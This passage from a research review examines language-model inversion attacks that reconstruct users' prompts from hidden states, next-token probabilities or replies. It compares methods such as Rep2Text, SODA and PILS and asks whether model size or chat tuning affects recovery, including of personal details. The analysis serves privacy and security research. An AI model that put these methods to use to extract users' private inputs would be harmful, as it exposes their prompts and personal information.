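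Preference training had a larger effect than any of these changes in size. Over four rounds it raised the 4B decoder's score by 0.235, more than twice the initial difference between the 0.6B and 8B decoders, and the 4B decoder overtook the 8B one. A smaller decoder also overtook a larger one on states from Mistral-Small-24B, where a 4B decoder rose from 0.411 to 0.638 and the 24B model decoding its own states rose from 0.473 to 0.587.

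Some of this improvement may come from the inverter learning to write what Qwen3-32B scores highly, since that model supplied most of the reward during training and also graded the final test. The quality of the reconstructed text also declined. With the 4B decoder, the share of outputs consisting largely of repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 36.6% over the four rounds.

A test on unfamiliar texts with a different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, helps to separate these effects. On 250 harmful requests, the 8B decoder's score for identifying what the user wanted rose from 0.64 to 0.77 after preference training. This suggests that the decoder really did get better at recovering the general meaning.

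On 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, however, the same training made some details harder to recover. The share of reconstructions that gave the patient's age to within two years fell from 49% to 27%. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as the question-answering model achieved with no reconstruction. The states still contained the patient's sex, since the earlier inverter could recover it, but preference training had taught the new inverter to write about other things.

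The clinical test also shows that the form of a question can greatly increase how often a decoder guesses. Three other systems, trained to answer questions directly from the state, gave a false name for the patient in 87% to 99% of cases and the right one in at most 9%. AVPO almost never recovered the name either, but it gave a false one in only 6% of cases before preference training and 10% afterwards.

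The best layer to invert seems to depend on the inverter. Zhao and colleagues' Rep2Text did best on Llama-3.1-8B at layers 10 to 15, and its ROUGE-1 fell from 0.48 to 0.40 by layer 30. AVPO did best at layer 31 of the instruction-tuned version. The texts, scores and versions of the target differ, so it is unclear what caused the disagreement, but the best layer for one inverter is not necessarily the layer where the target keeps the most information.

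### Why frozen decoders gave a different result

Rep2Text's experiments with decoder size seem to contradict the pattern above. Zhao and colleagues kept five decoders frozen and trained a separate adapter for each, always with the layer-10 states of Mistral-7B as input.

| Frozen decoder | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Topic preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
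| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

With 1,000 test passages, the standard error of each ROUGE-1 average is about 0.007, so the two Llama decoders are effectively tied. The 72B Qwen decoder has about the same ROUGE-1 score as they do, although it is up to 24 times as large. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the decoder's family matters more than its size. But they trained the Qwen decoders for five epochs instead of three, and the 32B run also used a higher learning rate and about twice the batch size. These settings may explain the dip at 32B and some of the difference between families.

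Size may have made so little difference because the decoder was frozen, which left only the adapter to learn to interpret the target's states. Based on the published dimensions, the adapter has roughly 120 million weights for the 3B decoder and 310 million for the 72B one, so a 24-fold increase in decoder size brings only about 2.5 times as many trained weights. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, every weight was trainable, so the largest inverter had 12 times as many trained weights as the smallest. AVPO trains only part of its decoder, but this still lets the decoder adapt to the states.

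Some evidence weakens this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues went on to train Rep2Text's decoder with LoRA, ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.03, even though they also added 960,000 training passages. Training the decoder therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. But they compared the five sizes using only frozen decoders, and the gain from training could be larger at other sizes.

The size ranges differ too. Morris and colleagues' largest inverter had 738 million parameters, and AVPO's only comparison within one model family stopped at 4 billion, while Rep2Text's smallest decoder had 3 billion. Perhaps a larger decoder helps until it can write fluent text from a modest amount of information, and after that the adapter or the training data limits the result. AVPO's 24B result suggests that improvement can continue beyond that point, but the 24B model comes from a different family,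 so its size may not explain the improvement.

The tests also measure different abilities. Rep2Text's main score counts matching words in 16-token passages, while AVPO's counts correct answers about texts of up to 64 tokens. A larger decoder has more world knowledge and may turn a vague indication of the topic into a more accurate description. That would help it answer questions about the gist more than it would help it recover the exact wording.

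The gap between a large and a small inverter can widen on unfamiliar text. Zhao and colleagues compared Rep2Text, which uses a frozen 14-billion-parameter decoder, with Vec2Text, an older inverter that they rebuilt around the 220-million-parameter T5-base. Both reconstructed texts of up to 32 tokens from Mistral-7B's hidden states. On Wikipedia, Rep2Text had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.41 and Vec2Text 0.38. On clinical summaries, which neither had seen in training, the scores were 0.37 and 0.14.

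Zhao and colleagues argue that decoder size alone is unlikely to explain this gap, since Rep2Text's 3B decoder did at least as well as its 14B one. However, even the 3B decoder is more than ten times the size of T5-base, and they compared the two decoders only on Wikipedia text. A small inverter might recover as much as a large one from familiar kinds of text but much less from unfamiliar kinds.

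To settle the question, researchers would need to train an inverter twice for each size of decoder in one family, using the same states, once with the decoder frozen and once with it trained too. They would also need to repeat the random-pairing control at every size, because a larger decoder is usually better at predicting text without any state. It therefore lowers both terms in the formula for usable information, and its reconstruction score can rise even if it reads no more from the state than a smaller decoder does. Rep2Text's control covered only the 3B decoder, and the size comparisons by Morris and colleagues and for AVPO had no such control.

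### How much text one vector can produce

Sastre and Rosá (2025) found a strong effect of model size in *Memory Tokens*, but they measured something else. They added a new token to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that token's embedding, using gradient descent, until the model wrote out a chosen text when given only this token. They counted an attempt as a failure if the model didn't reproduce the text exactly within 3,000 steps.

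Each of the three sets contained 20 texts. Two sets came from an English blog post, cut into pieces of 100 characters (about 23 tokens) for one set and 1,000 characters (about 213 tokens) for the other. The third came from a Spanish university website, and its texts averaged about 237 tokens.

| Model | Embedding length | Short English texts | Long English texts | Spanish texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
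| GPT-2 | 768 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 17 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Sastre and Rosá found the vector by using the text itself as the training target, and no model read the text to produce it. Their result therefore measures how much text a decoder can produce from the best possible input vector. It doesn't establish that the hidden states of larger models are easier to invert, because an inverter has to work with whatever vector the target model computed and doesn't have the text to check against.

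Rep2Text recovered only about half the tokens in a 16-token passage because it is hard to find the right vector from the target's state, not because the vector is too small. A vector of 4,096 numbers was enough for an 8B model to write more than 200 tokens exactly. Sastre and Rosá make a similar comparison with 500xCompressor, which trains a model to compress a text of comparable length into one token. With the 8B version of Llama 3, it reached a ROUGE-1 of only about 0.6.

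The experiment can't separate the effects of a larger decoder and a longer vector, because both grow together across the four models. The search also made less progress in small models. On the long English texts, it took an average of 2,988 of its 3,000 steps with the 1B model, compared with 708 with the 8B model, which had a higher learning rate. Some of the failed searches might have succeeded with more steps or different settings.

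### Separating the target from the inverter

If a larger or tuned target model gets a lower reconstruction score, researchers can test whether the inverter's size affects the difference by training a new inverter of each size for each of several target models. They would use the same texts and the same rule for choosing the layer throughout, but tune the training settings for each combination. They would also repeat the runs with different random seeds and include the random-pairing control each time. They would mainly look at how the gap between the targets' scores changes as the inverter grows.

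The numbers below are invented. They show two possible outcomes for targets A and B, each scored out of 100.

| Inverter size | A, gap closes | B, gap closes | A, gap persists | B, gap persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 40 | 28 | 40 | 28 |
| 1 billion | 52 | 46 | 52 | 41 |
| 10 billion | 57 | 56 | 53 | 42 |

With the smallest inverter, B looks much harder to invert in both cases. When a larger inverter closes the gap, it recovers nearly as much from B as from A, so B's states still contained the information that the smaller inverter missed. An attacker limited to a small inverter would still recover less from B than from A.

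A closing gap doesn't prove that the two sets of states contain equal amounts of information either. Both scores might be near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to see, or the larger decoder might be filling in more of the missing text. Log-losses, after subtracting each inverter's loss on unrelated pairs, are therefore a better comparison than a score such as BLEU. The equal scores might also hold only for the kind of text tested.

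If the gap persists when the scores have almost stopped rising, inverter size is unlikely to be the cause. B's states are then harder to read with this inverter design, at least with this amount of training data. The experiment can't show that B has discarded information, because a new adapter or more data might close the remaining gap. For example, Morris and colleagues' inverter with the learned projection scored 4.1 on outputs from which another design of the same size scored 38.5. The injectivity results also make it likely that both sets of states still determine nearly all ordinary inputs.

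AVPO's published scores include a small grid of this kind, with two targets and two sizes of Qwen3 decoder. Before preference training, the 0.6B decoder scored 0.023 higher on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than on Mistral-Small-24B, while the 4B decoder scored 0.022 lower on Llama than on Mistral. The target that looks slightly easier to invert therefore changes with the decoder, though differences this small may be due to chance or to the choice of layer.

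## Whether larger models are easier or harder to invert

A target model's size doesn't seem to change whether its last-token state determines an ordinary input, but it could change how much of that input an inverter recovers. Recovery could plausibly improve or worsen as models get larger.

Larger models usually have wider hidden states, which gives them more room to represent earlier tokens distinctly. A state has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, 1,600 in the largest and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. A larger model's states may also retain information about more of the earlier tokens, because a better language model uses details from farther back in the text to predict the next word.

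Larger models also have more layers (48 in the largest GPT-2, 12 in the smallest), so an inverter has to separate information about the input from the results of more computation. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) found that images were harder to reconstruct from later layers of an image network.

For short inputs, the capacity of the hidden state is unlikely to determine whether larger models are easier or harder to invert. The smallest GPT-2 has a hidden state of 768 entries, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, while a sequence of 16 tokens from its vocabulary needs at most 250 bits. No model uses all those bits to store its input, but extra width should matter much more for inputs of hundreds of tokens than for the short inputs in most of these experiments.

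### Four sizes of GPT-2

Morris and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of how a language model's size affects inversion. They trained a separate 60-million-parameter inverter for each of four GPT-2 models, using the same short prompts as in their comparison of inverter sizes.

| Target parameters | BLEU | Token F1 (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 38.5 | 60.1 |
| 355 million | 38.4 | 59.8 |
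| 774 million | 39.4 | 60.2 |
| 1,558 million | 39.2 | 60.0 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 for BLEU and 1.3 for token F1. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the largest and smallest targets runs from about −3.5 to +4.9 BLEU points. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of model size but not a small one. Minor details of the set-up had effects of similar size. When the inverter for the smallest target received 32-bit instead of 16-bit log-probabilities, its score rose to 39.7, higher than that of any larger target.

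This comparison avoids most of the usual problems. The four models share training data and a tokenizer, so their next-token distributions all have the same number of entries. The inverter had the same number of weights for each model, even though the largest model's hidden state is twice as wide as the smallest's.

The main weakness of Morris and colleagues' comparison of four target models is its small inverter, which has 60 million parameters. A larger inverter recovered much more from the 117-million-parameter target, but they didn't try larger inverters on the other three. The distributions of the larger targets might contain more usable information that the small inverter can't extract. They write that model scaling doesn't affect their technique, but their evidence is limited to short prompts, one small inverter and a 13-fold range of target sizes in a single model family.

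### Searching for the input with SODA

A search through possible inputs avoids the limits of a trained inverter. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, describe a search method called SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam). It needs the target's weights, as SipIt does, but it can work from a single next-token distribution instead of the states of all positions. It also needs the length of the input. The search runs as follows:

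1. At each unknown position, give every token in the vocabulary a weight. The weights start out equal and always sum to one.
2. Average the token embeddings using these weights, feed the averages to the model and compare its next-token distribution with the observed one.
3. Use the gradient of the mismatch to adjust the weights, then pull them slightly back towards equality.
4. Run the model on the tokens with the highest weights. If they reproduce the observed distribution, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

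SODA clears the optimiser's running averages every 50 steps and restarts from new random weights every 1,500 steps. These resets help it escape combinations of tokens that no small adjustment would improve.

Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on five models, using 1,000 sequences of random tokens at each length from 1 to 10. Context doesn't help predict random tokens, so a language prior can't raise the scores. The table shows the percentage of sequences that SODA recovered exactly within 100,000 steps. The last column is the average over all ten lengths.

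| Target | Layers | Width | Vocabulary | 4 tokens | 5 tokens | 6 tokens | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 4 | 768 | 50,257 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 95.9 | 86.7 | 66.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 50,257 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 29.4 | 12.9 | 61.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 50,257 | 98.9 | 92.2 | 71.4 | 32.9 | 10.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 24 | 896 | 151,936 | 87.2 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 11.1 | 2.1 | 49.3 |
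| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36 | 2,048 | 151,936 | 74.1 | 42.4 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 42.7 |

SODA, a search method, did equally well on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL, the smallest and largest targets in Morris and colleagues' test of a trained inverter. Size therefore made little difference within the GPT-2 family for either method. (Skapars and colleagues list GPT-2 Small at 85 million parameters because they leave out its embeddings.)

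The choice of method made far more difference. Skapars and colleagues also trained a 60-million-parameter inverter, based on Morris and colleagues' design, on 400,000 random sequences. It recovered 3.9% of the test sequences exactly from TinyStories-33M's distributions, while SODA recovered 79.5%.

With the two Qwen models, by contrast, SODA recovered fewer sequences from the larger one. At five tokens, it recovered 67.4% from the 0.5B model and 42.4% from the 3B model, a gap many times larger than the sampling error. The lower rate may come from a failure of the search rather than a loss of information. In tests on TinyStories-33M with complete distributions, every text that passed SODA's final check was the true input. If the same holds for Qwen, then in the failed cases the correct input would have passed the check, but the search never reached it.

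The settings may have contributed too. Skapars and colleagues tuned SODA separately for each target, and used a learning rate ten times higher for the 3B model than for the 0.5B model. They did most of this tuning with searches of only 1,000 steps, so the settings may not have been the best for searches a hundred times as long.

Every target also had the same number of steps, and each step takes longer on a larger model. A full search on Qwen-2.5-3B took about 25 minutes per input. With equal computing time, the gap between the Qwen models would probably grow, and GPT-2 XL would probably fall behind GPT-2 Small. For an attacker who has to search, a larger model therefore takes more computing time to invert even when the success rate per step is the same.

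TinyStories-33M has the same width and vocabulary as GPT-2 Small but a third as many layers, and SODA recovered far more from it than from GPT-2 Small at lengths of seven or eight tokens. Additional layers might hinder inversion, but GPT-2 XL has four times as many layers as GPT-2 Small and was no harder to invert. Its greater width might have compensated for the extra layers, but Qwen-2.5-3B is more than twice as wide as Qwen-2.5-0.5B and was still harder to invert. TinyStories-33M also differs from GPT-2 in its training data, which was simple children's stories.

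Skapars and colleagues conclude that input length and vocabulary size matter more than parameter count. The evidence for length is strong. For GPT-2 XL, the success rate fell from 92.2% at five tokens to 32.9% at seven. In a separate test on TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered none of 5,000 texts in full and less than 1% of their private tokens. These texts contained personal details and were 15 to 24 tokens long.

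The evidence for vocabulary size is weaker, because the only models with the larger vocabulary are the two from the Qwen family. A larger vocabulary allows more possible inputs of the same length, with each random token carrying 17.2 bits for Qwen and 15.6 for GPT-2. But SODA recovered six-token sequences from GPT-2 Small (94 bits) more often than five-token sequences from Qwen-2.5-0.5B (86 bits), so the number of possible inputs can't be the only reason Qwen was harder to invert.

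It is also unclear whether the comparison of sizes would hold for ordinary text. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 79.5% of random sequences, 87.6% of Reddit comments and 95.7% of children's stories like those in the model's training data. Skapars and colleagues suggest that a model's output contains more information about text it was trained to predict. If so, ordinary text might also be easier to recover from a larger model that predicts it better, and a test with random tokens would not show this.

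### Llama at 3B and 8B

Both tests above used next-token distributions, which correspond to the final layer. Rep2Text can also invert earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of six layers in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 16-token Wikipedia passages, and the frozen decoder was always the 8B model. The two target models have 28 and 32 layers, so the table matches layers by relative depth.

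| Approximate depth | 3B layer | 3B ROUGE-1 | 8B layer | 8B ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 32% | 9 | 0.46 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 47% | 13 | 0.46 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 63% | 18 | 0.42 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 78% | 22 | 0.39 | 25 | 0.42 |
| 93% | 26 | 0.38 | 30 | 0.40 |

The larger model was slightly easier to invert at all six depths. Each score has a standard error of about 0.007, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all six being in the same direction.

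The 8B model had two advantages that don't depend on what its states contain. One was that it decoded its own states. This probably mattered little, because the 3B model's states gave about the same score, 0.46, when the 3B model decoded them itself.

The other advantage is a larger adapter. The adapter's first matrix has as many columns as the state has entries and half as many rows, so widening the state from 3,072 to 4,096 entries makes it about 1.8 times as large. The second matrix, which holds most of the weights, grows by a third. The whole adapter is only about 1.2 times as large, with about 143 million weights for the 8B target and 118 million for the 3B one, because the 3B target needs an extra matrix to convert its states to the decoder's width.

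Widening the adapter's hidden layer had little effect on the 8B target, so the larger adapter is unlikely to explain much of the gap. However, the gap is only 0.02. Zhao and colleagues could check the effect of adapter size by widening the 3B adapter's hidden layer from 1,536 units to about 1,900, which would give both adapters the same number of weights.

Here too, model size has a much smaller effect than passage length. Doubling the passages from 16 to 32 tokens lowered the 8B model's ROUGE-1 from 0.48 to 0.40. A wider state should help most with long inputs, but Zhao and colleagues report results for passages of 128 and 256 tokens only for the 3B model, which scored 0.30 at both lengths.

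### Why comparisons between families can mislead

In Rep2Text, results differ most between model families. The next table gives each target's results at the layer with the highest ROUGE-1, again with Llama-3.1-8B as the decoder. GPT-4.1-mini graded how well each reconstruction preserved the passage's names and other entities, and how well it preserved the topic.

| Target | Width | Layers | Best layer | ROUGE-1 | Entities | Topic |
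|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 28 | 9 or 13 | 0.46 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Gemma-7B | 3,072 | 28 | 26 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32 | 10 or 15 | 0.48 | 0.74–0.75 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 32 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The jump from 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.64 for Gemma-7B may not be an effect of size, since Llama-3.1-8B is about as large as Gemma-7B and scored only 0.48. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same width and number of layers, and therefore the same adapter size, yet their scores differ by 0.07, more than three times the gap between the two Llama models. Gemma-7B and Llama-3.2-3B also share a width and number of layers, and their scores differ even more. Differences in width, layer count or adapter size therefore can't explain either gap.

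The ranking also depends on the metric. Gemma-7B had the highest ROUGE-1, meaning that an inverter recovered more of the exact words from its states, but it had the lowest scores for names and topic, below those of the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

The choice of layer can also reverse the ranking. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues inverted layer 10 of every target and reported a ROUGE-1 of 0.52 for Mistral-7B and 0.49 for Gemma-7B. They concluded that Mistral's states were the easiest to invert. When they later tested several layers of each model, Gemma had the higher ROUGE-1, at 0.64 to Mistral's 0.55.

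Gemma's scores ranged from 0.45 at layer 4 to 0.64 at layer 26, a larger difference than between any two targets at layer 10. Layer 26 was the last layer tested, so a later one might do even better. The other three models did best in their early or middle layers. A comparison at one fixed layer can therefore favor whichever model is easiest to read at that layer. Comparing models only at the final layer, as the GPT-2 tests do, has the same weakness if their best layers are earlier.

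Differences between tokenizers also complicate the comparison. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times the size of Mistral-7B's, so 16 Llama tokens usually cover more text. If Zhao and colleagues cut the passages with each target's own tokenizer, the Llama states encoded more words. This could account for part of Mistral's lead, but Gemma had the highest ROUGE-1 despite having an even larger vocabulary than Llama 3.

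### Targets above 8B

In their later work on AVPO, Zhao and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Mistral-Small-24B. The table shows the question-answering scores for two decoders before preference training and after one round.

| Decoder | Stage | 8B target | 24B target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Before | 0.348 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | After one round | 0.409 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-4B | Before | 0.389 | 0.411 |
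| Qwen3-4B | After one round | 0.472 | 0.503 |

One round of preference training removed the smaller target's lead with the 0.6B decoder, but the larger target stayed ahead with the 4B decoder. On a test set of 1,560 texts, chance could produce differences of up to about 0.03, so only the last row suggests a real gap. Zhao and colleagues also tested UAV, a related system that answers questions directly from the hidden state. With the same 4B decoder, it scored 0.439 on the 8B target and 0.433 on the 24B target.

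The targets also differ in family and in the layers that Zhao and colleagues selected. They used layer 31 of the 8B model for both decoders, but for the 24B model they used layer 39 with the 0.6B decoder and layer 34 with the 4B decoder, so these results can't isolate the effect of size. They still make a large effect of size less likely, because the differences in family and layer would have to cancel it almost exactly.

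Attacks on much larger models don't settle the question either. Dong and colleagues inverted models of up to 70B parameters, but they used the states of all positions. Morris and colleagues trained inverters on Llama 2 7B and tested them on the 13B and 70B versions, which measures how well an inverter transfers rather than how invertible the larger models are.

Comparisons within a model family best isolate the effect of size. For GPT-2, size made no detectable difference with either method. SODA found the larger Qwen model harder to invert, perhaps because of its settings, and Rep2Text found the larger Llama model slightly easier. These results show no consistent trend to extend to models of 70 billion parameters or more, and the largest model tested in these three families had 8 billion.

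## Whether instruction and safety tuning remove information about the input

Morris and colleagues suggested that the reinforcement learning behind Llama 2 Chat may have reduced the information about the prompt in the model's next-token probabilities. Nazir and colleagues went further and called chat models "inherently harder to invert". The case for saying that tuning removes information about the input goes roughly like this:

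1. Inverters score lower on a tuned model than on its base model.
2. The inverter doesn't cause the difference.
3. The inverters read next-token distributions, which stand in for hidden states.
4. Tuning therefore removes information about the input from the hidden states.

Taken literally, the conclusion conflicts with the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, at least for the kinds of tuning the theorem covers. Tuning could still reduce how much information can be recovered, and the scores are relevant to that weaker claim.

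### Two different results for Llama 2 Chat

Morris and colleagues trained one inverter on Llama 2 7B and another on its chat version. They built both from T5-base and used the same collection of instructions. On held-out prompts from this collection, their table has these results, each with its standard error:

| Target | BLEU | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59.21 ± 2.11 | 26.6 ± 2.8 | 77.8 ± 1.3 |
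| Llama 2 7B Chat | 58.26 ± 1.76 | 23.4 ± 2.7 | 75.8 ± 1.3 |

In the text, however, they give the average BLEU scores as 59 and 52, and they suggest a loss of information based on this larger gap. The version published at ICLR still contains both sets of numbers.

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference in BLEU is √(2.11² + 1.76²), or 2.75. The table's gap of 0.95 points is about 0.3 standard errors, too small to distinguish from no difference. A gap of 7 points, however, would be about 2.5 standard errors, which chance alone would produce roughly once in 80 comparisons. The table's gaps in exact match and token F1 are also small, at 0.8 and 1.1 standard errors.

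Nazir and colleagues, including Morris, list two results for the older method on Llama 2 Chat that explain the discrepancy. The original inverter scored 51.7, which matches the text, and a variant optimised for Llama 2 Chat scored 58.3, which matches the table. The table therefore compares an ordinary inverter for the base model with an optimised one for the chat model.

Nazir and colleagues also trained their own one-step inverter on each model. The next table lists all the results that use a single next-token distribution. It covers the held-out instructions and two sets of unfamiliar prompts: requests for code, and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, many of which are toxic.

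| Prompts | Inverter | Base BLEU | Chat BLEU | Base token F1 | Chat token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Original | 59.2 | 51.7 | 77.8 | 70.9 |
| Instructions | Optimised for chat | – | 58.3 | – | 75.8 |
| Instructions | Nazir, one step | 59.3 | 55.3 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Code | Original | 46.2 | 34.6 | 74.9 | 65.2 |
| Code | Optimised for chat | – | 44.4 | – | 73.9 |
| Code | Nazir, one step | 44.8 | 38.9 | 74.5 | 68.1 |
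| Anthropic | Original | 25.1 | 14.7 | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| Anthropic | Optimised for chat | – | 25.6 | – | 54.2 |
| Anthropic | Nazir, one step | 22.8 | 13.6 | 53.0 | 39.6 |

When both target models have the same inverter design, the chat model scores lower on all three sets. The BLEU gaps are 2.4, 4.8 and 5.0 standard errors for the original design. Nazir and colleagues tested their design on more prompts, and its gaps are 2.7, 5.2 and 10.7 standard errors. The claim that tuned models give lower scores therefore holds for Llama 2 when the inverter designs match.

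The claim that the inverter isn't to blame is much less well supported. Optimising the inverter for the chat model raised BLEU by 7 to 11 points on every set and removed most or all of the gap with the base model. On the Anthropic prompts, the chat model scored slightly higher than the base model in BLEU and exact match (6.6% against 6.3%), though slightly lower in token F1. The target model and its distributions hadn't changed, so the original inverter had failed to recover information that was already there.

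This doesn't prove that the two models' distributions are equally informative. Nazir and colleagues describe the variant only as optimised for Llama 2 Chat, and there is no matching variant for the base model. Similar optimisation might have raised the base model's score too.

### What one training run per model can support

The standard errors above account only for the random choice of test prompts. Judging by the size of these errors, Morris and colleagues used about 250 prompts from each set, and Nazir and colleagues about 1,000. Training adds further variation, because another run with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different inverter. Neither paper reports repeated runs, so the size of this variation is unknown.

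Other published scores for the same method suggest results can shift by several points. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) reports a BLEU of 55.6 for the base model and 53.4 for the chat model, each with a standard error of 1.1. The gap of 2.2 points is 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. Published scores for this method on Llama 2 Chat include 51.7, 53.4 and 58.3, a spread nearly as large as the biggest reported gap between the base and chat models on these instructions. Some of that spread comes from the optimised variant rather than from chance.

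The training data matters even more. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, trained the older method on 15,000 prompts from each of eight datasets instead of 2.33 million. Its average BLEU on Llama 2 Chat was 21.5. Most of the difference between that score and a base-model score of 59 from another paper probably comes from the training data and test sets rather than from tuning.

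With one run per model, a gap of several standard errors shows only that one trained inverter beats another on prompts of that kind. To attribute the gap to the target models, researchers would need several runs for each model and equal effort in adapting the inverter to each. The gap has the same direction across two inverter designs and three sets of prompts, which makes a fluke less likely, but both designs use T5-base and may share a weakness on chat models.

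### Harmful prompts and personal details

If safety tuning hides the input, the effect should be strongest for prompts that a chat model refuses. With the original design, the matched inverters' gap in token F1 was largest on the Anthropic prompts, at 15.2 points, compared with 9.7 on code and 6.9 on ordinary instructions. But the optimised variant cut the gap on the Anthropic prompts to 1.6 points, less than one standard error. Most of the apparent loss was again due to the original design failing to recover information that was still in the hidden states.

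The Anthropic prompts don't isolate the effect of refusals, because they include harmless requests as well as harmful ones and neither paper scores the refused prompts separately. Part of the low score also comes from the inverter generating too much text. The prompts average 17.9 tokens, but Morris and colleagues' reconstructions of them average 39.5.

Morris and colleagues also tested how well the inverters recovered personal details. They took names, dates, countries and nationalities from two collections of biographies, one synthetic and one from Wikipedia, and inserted them into prompts modelled on their training instructions. The table shows the percentage of each kind of detail that the inverters recovered exactly.

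| Detail | Synthetic, base | Synthetic, chat | Wikipedia, base | Wikipedia, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 87.2 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| Nationality | 64.5 | 64.8 | 34.2 | 32.2 |
| Day | 9.0 | 7.4 | 13.8 | 12.5 |
| Month | 15.0 | 15.8 | 17.7 | 7.7 |
| Year | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| First name | 5.9 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Last name | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The base model leads in seven of the 14 comparisons, the chat model leads in six and one is a tie. The only large gap is for months in the Wikipedia set, at 2.4 standard errors. With 14 independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one gap that large about one time in five.

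How well the inverters recover a detail depends far more on the kind of detail than on the kind of model. A country often determines what a question is about, as in a request for the capital of Uzbekistan, whereas a surname in a word problem about loaves of bread could be almost anything. For one such problem, the base model's inverter replaced "Qahtani" with "Sally". The low scores for names may reflect the inverters' failure to read them rather than their absence from the hidden states.

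### Reading the reply as well as the prompt

Nazir and colleagues' main method is PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences). The target model starts its reply, always choosing the most likely token, and the inverter receives a compressed next-token distribution from every step. The researchers trained inverters on up to 32 steps and found that those trained on several steps improved further when given even more steps at test time.

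The extra steps change what the comparison measures, because the later distributions also reflect the words of the reply. If the first state already determines the prompt, these words add no information, because the prompt also determines the reply. But they can make the prompt much easier to recover, for example when the reply repeats the question.

This table shows exact-match percentages for the inverters trained on one step and on 16 steps. The last two columns show results for the 16-step inverters when tested with 32 steps.

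| Prompts | Base, 1 step | Chat, 1 step | Base, 16 steps | Chat, 16 steps | Base, 32 steps | Chat, 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 27.0 | 24.3 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 51.2 | 45.4 |
| Code | 9.1 | 3.2 | 34.6 | 23.4 | 48.1 | 56.7 |
| Anthropic | 4.1 | 1.5 | 27.8 | 6.6 | 35.4 | 9.9 |

Nazir and colleagues attribute the gaps to repetition. Base models tend to continue a text by repeating it word for word, while chat models learn to avoid this and paraphrase instead. A paraphrase gives the inverter mainly the meaning of the text, not its exact wording. This explanation fits the results on the Anthropic prompts, where the base model's lead grows from 2.6 percentage points with one step to 25.5 with 32 steps.

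It fits the code prompts less well. With 32 steps, the inverter recovered 56.7% of them exactly from the chat model and 48.1% from the base model, a gap of nearly four standard errors. Some prompts seem to be easier to recover from a chat model because it restates the request before answering. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 Chat was asked for a Python script to average the numbers in an array. It began its answer by describing the script in almost the same words as the request, which the inverter recovered perfectly.

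A refusal reveals less about the prompt. In another example, someone asks for the best way to kill a human being, and the chat model replies with general remarks about its ethical guidelines and the worth of all individuals. These remarks reveal the subject but little of the wording. The results from many steps therefore depend heavily on how much of the prompt the reply repeats, so they can't isolate tuning's effect on the state at the end of the prompt.

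Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with output2prompt, an inverter that uses the text of 64 sampled replies to each prompt and no probabilities.

| Target | BLEU | Exact match (%) | Cosine similarity (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 67.7 | 41.0 | 96.7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.8 | 21.1 | 96.7 |

They conclude that the base model's replies leak more about the prompt. Reconstructions from the chat model's replies matched the prompt exactly much less often, even though those replies could be up to 64 tokens long, compared with 32 for the base model. Cosine similarity, which compares the meaning of the original and the reconstruction using vectors from an embedding model, was the same for both. That would fit a loss of wording but not of meaning, although Nazir and colleagues warn that cosine similarity tends to be very high for all methods and so may not distinguish between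 them.

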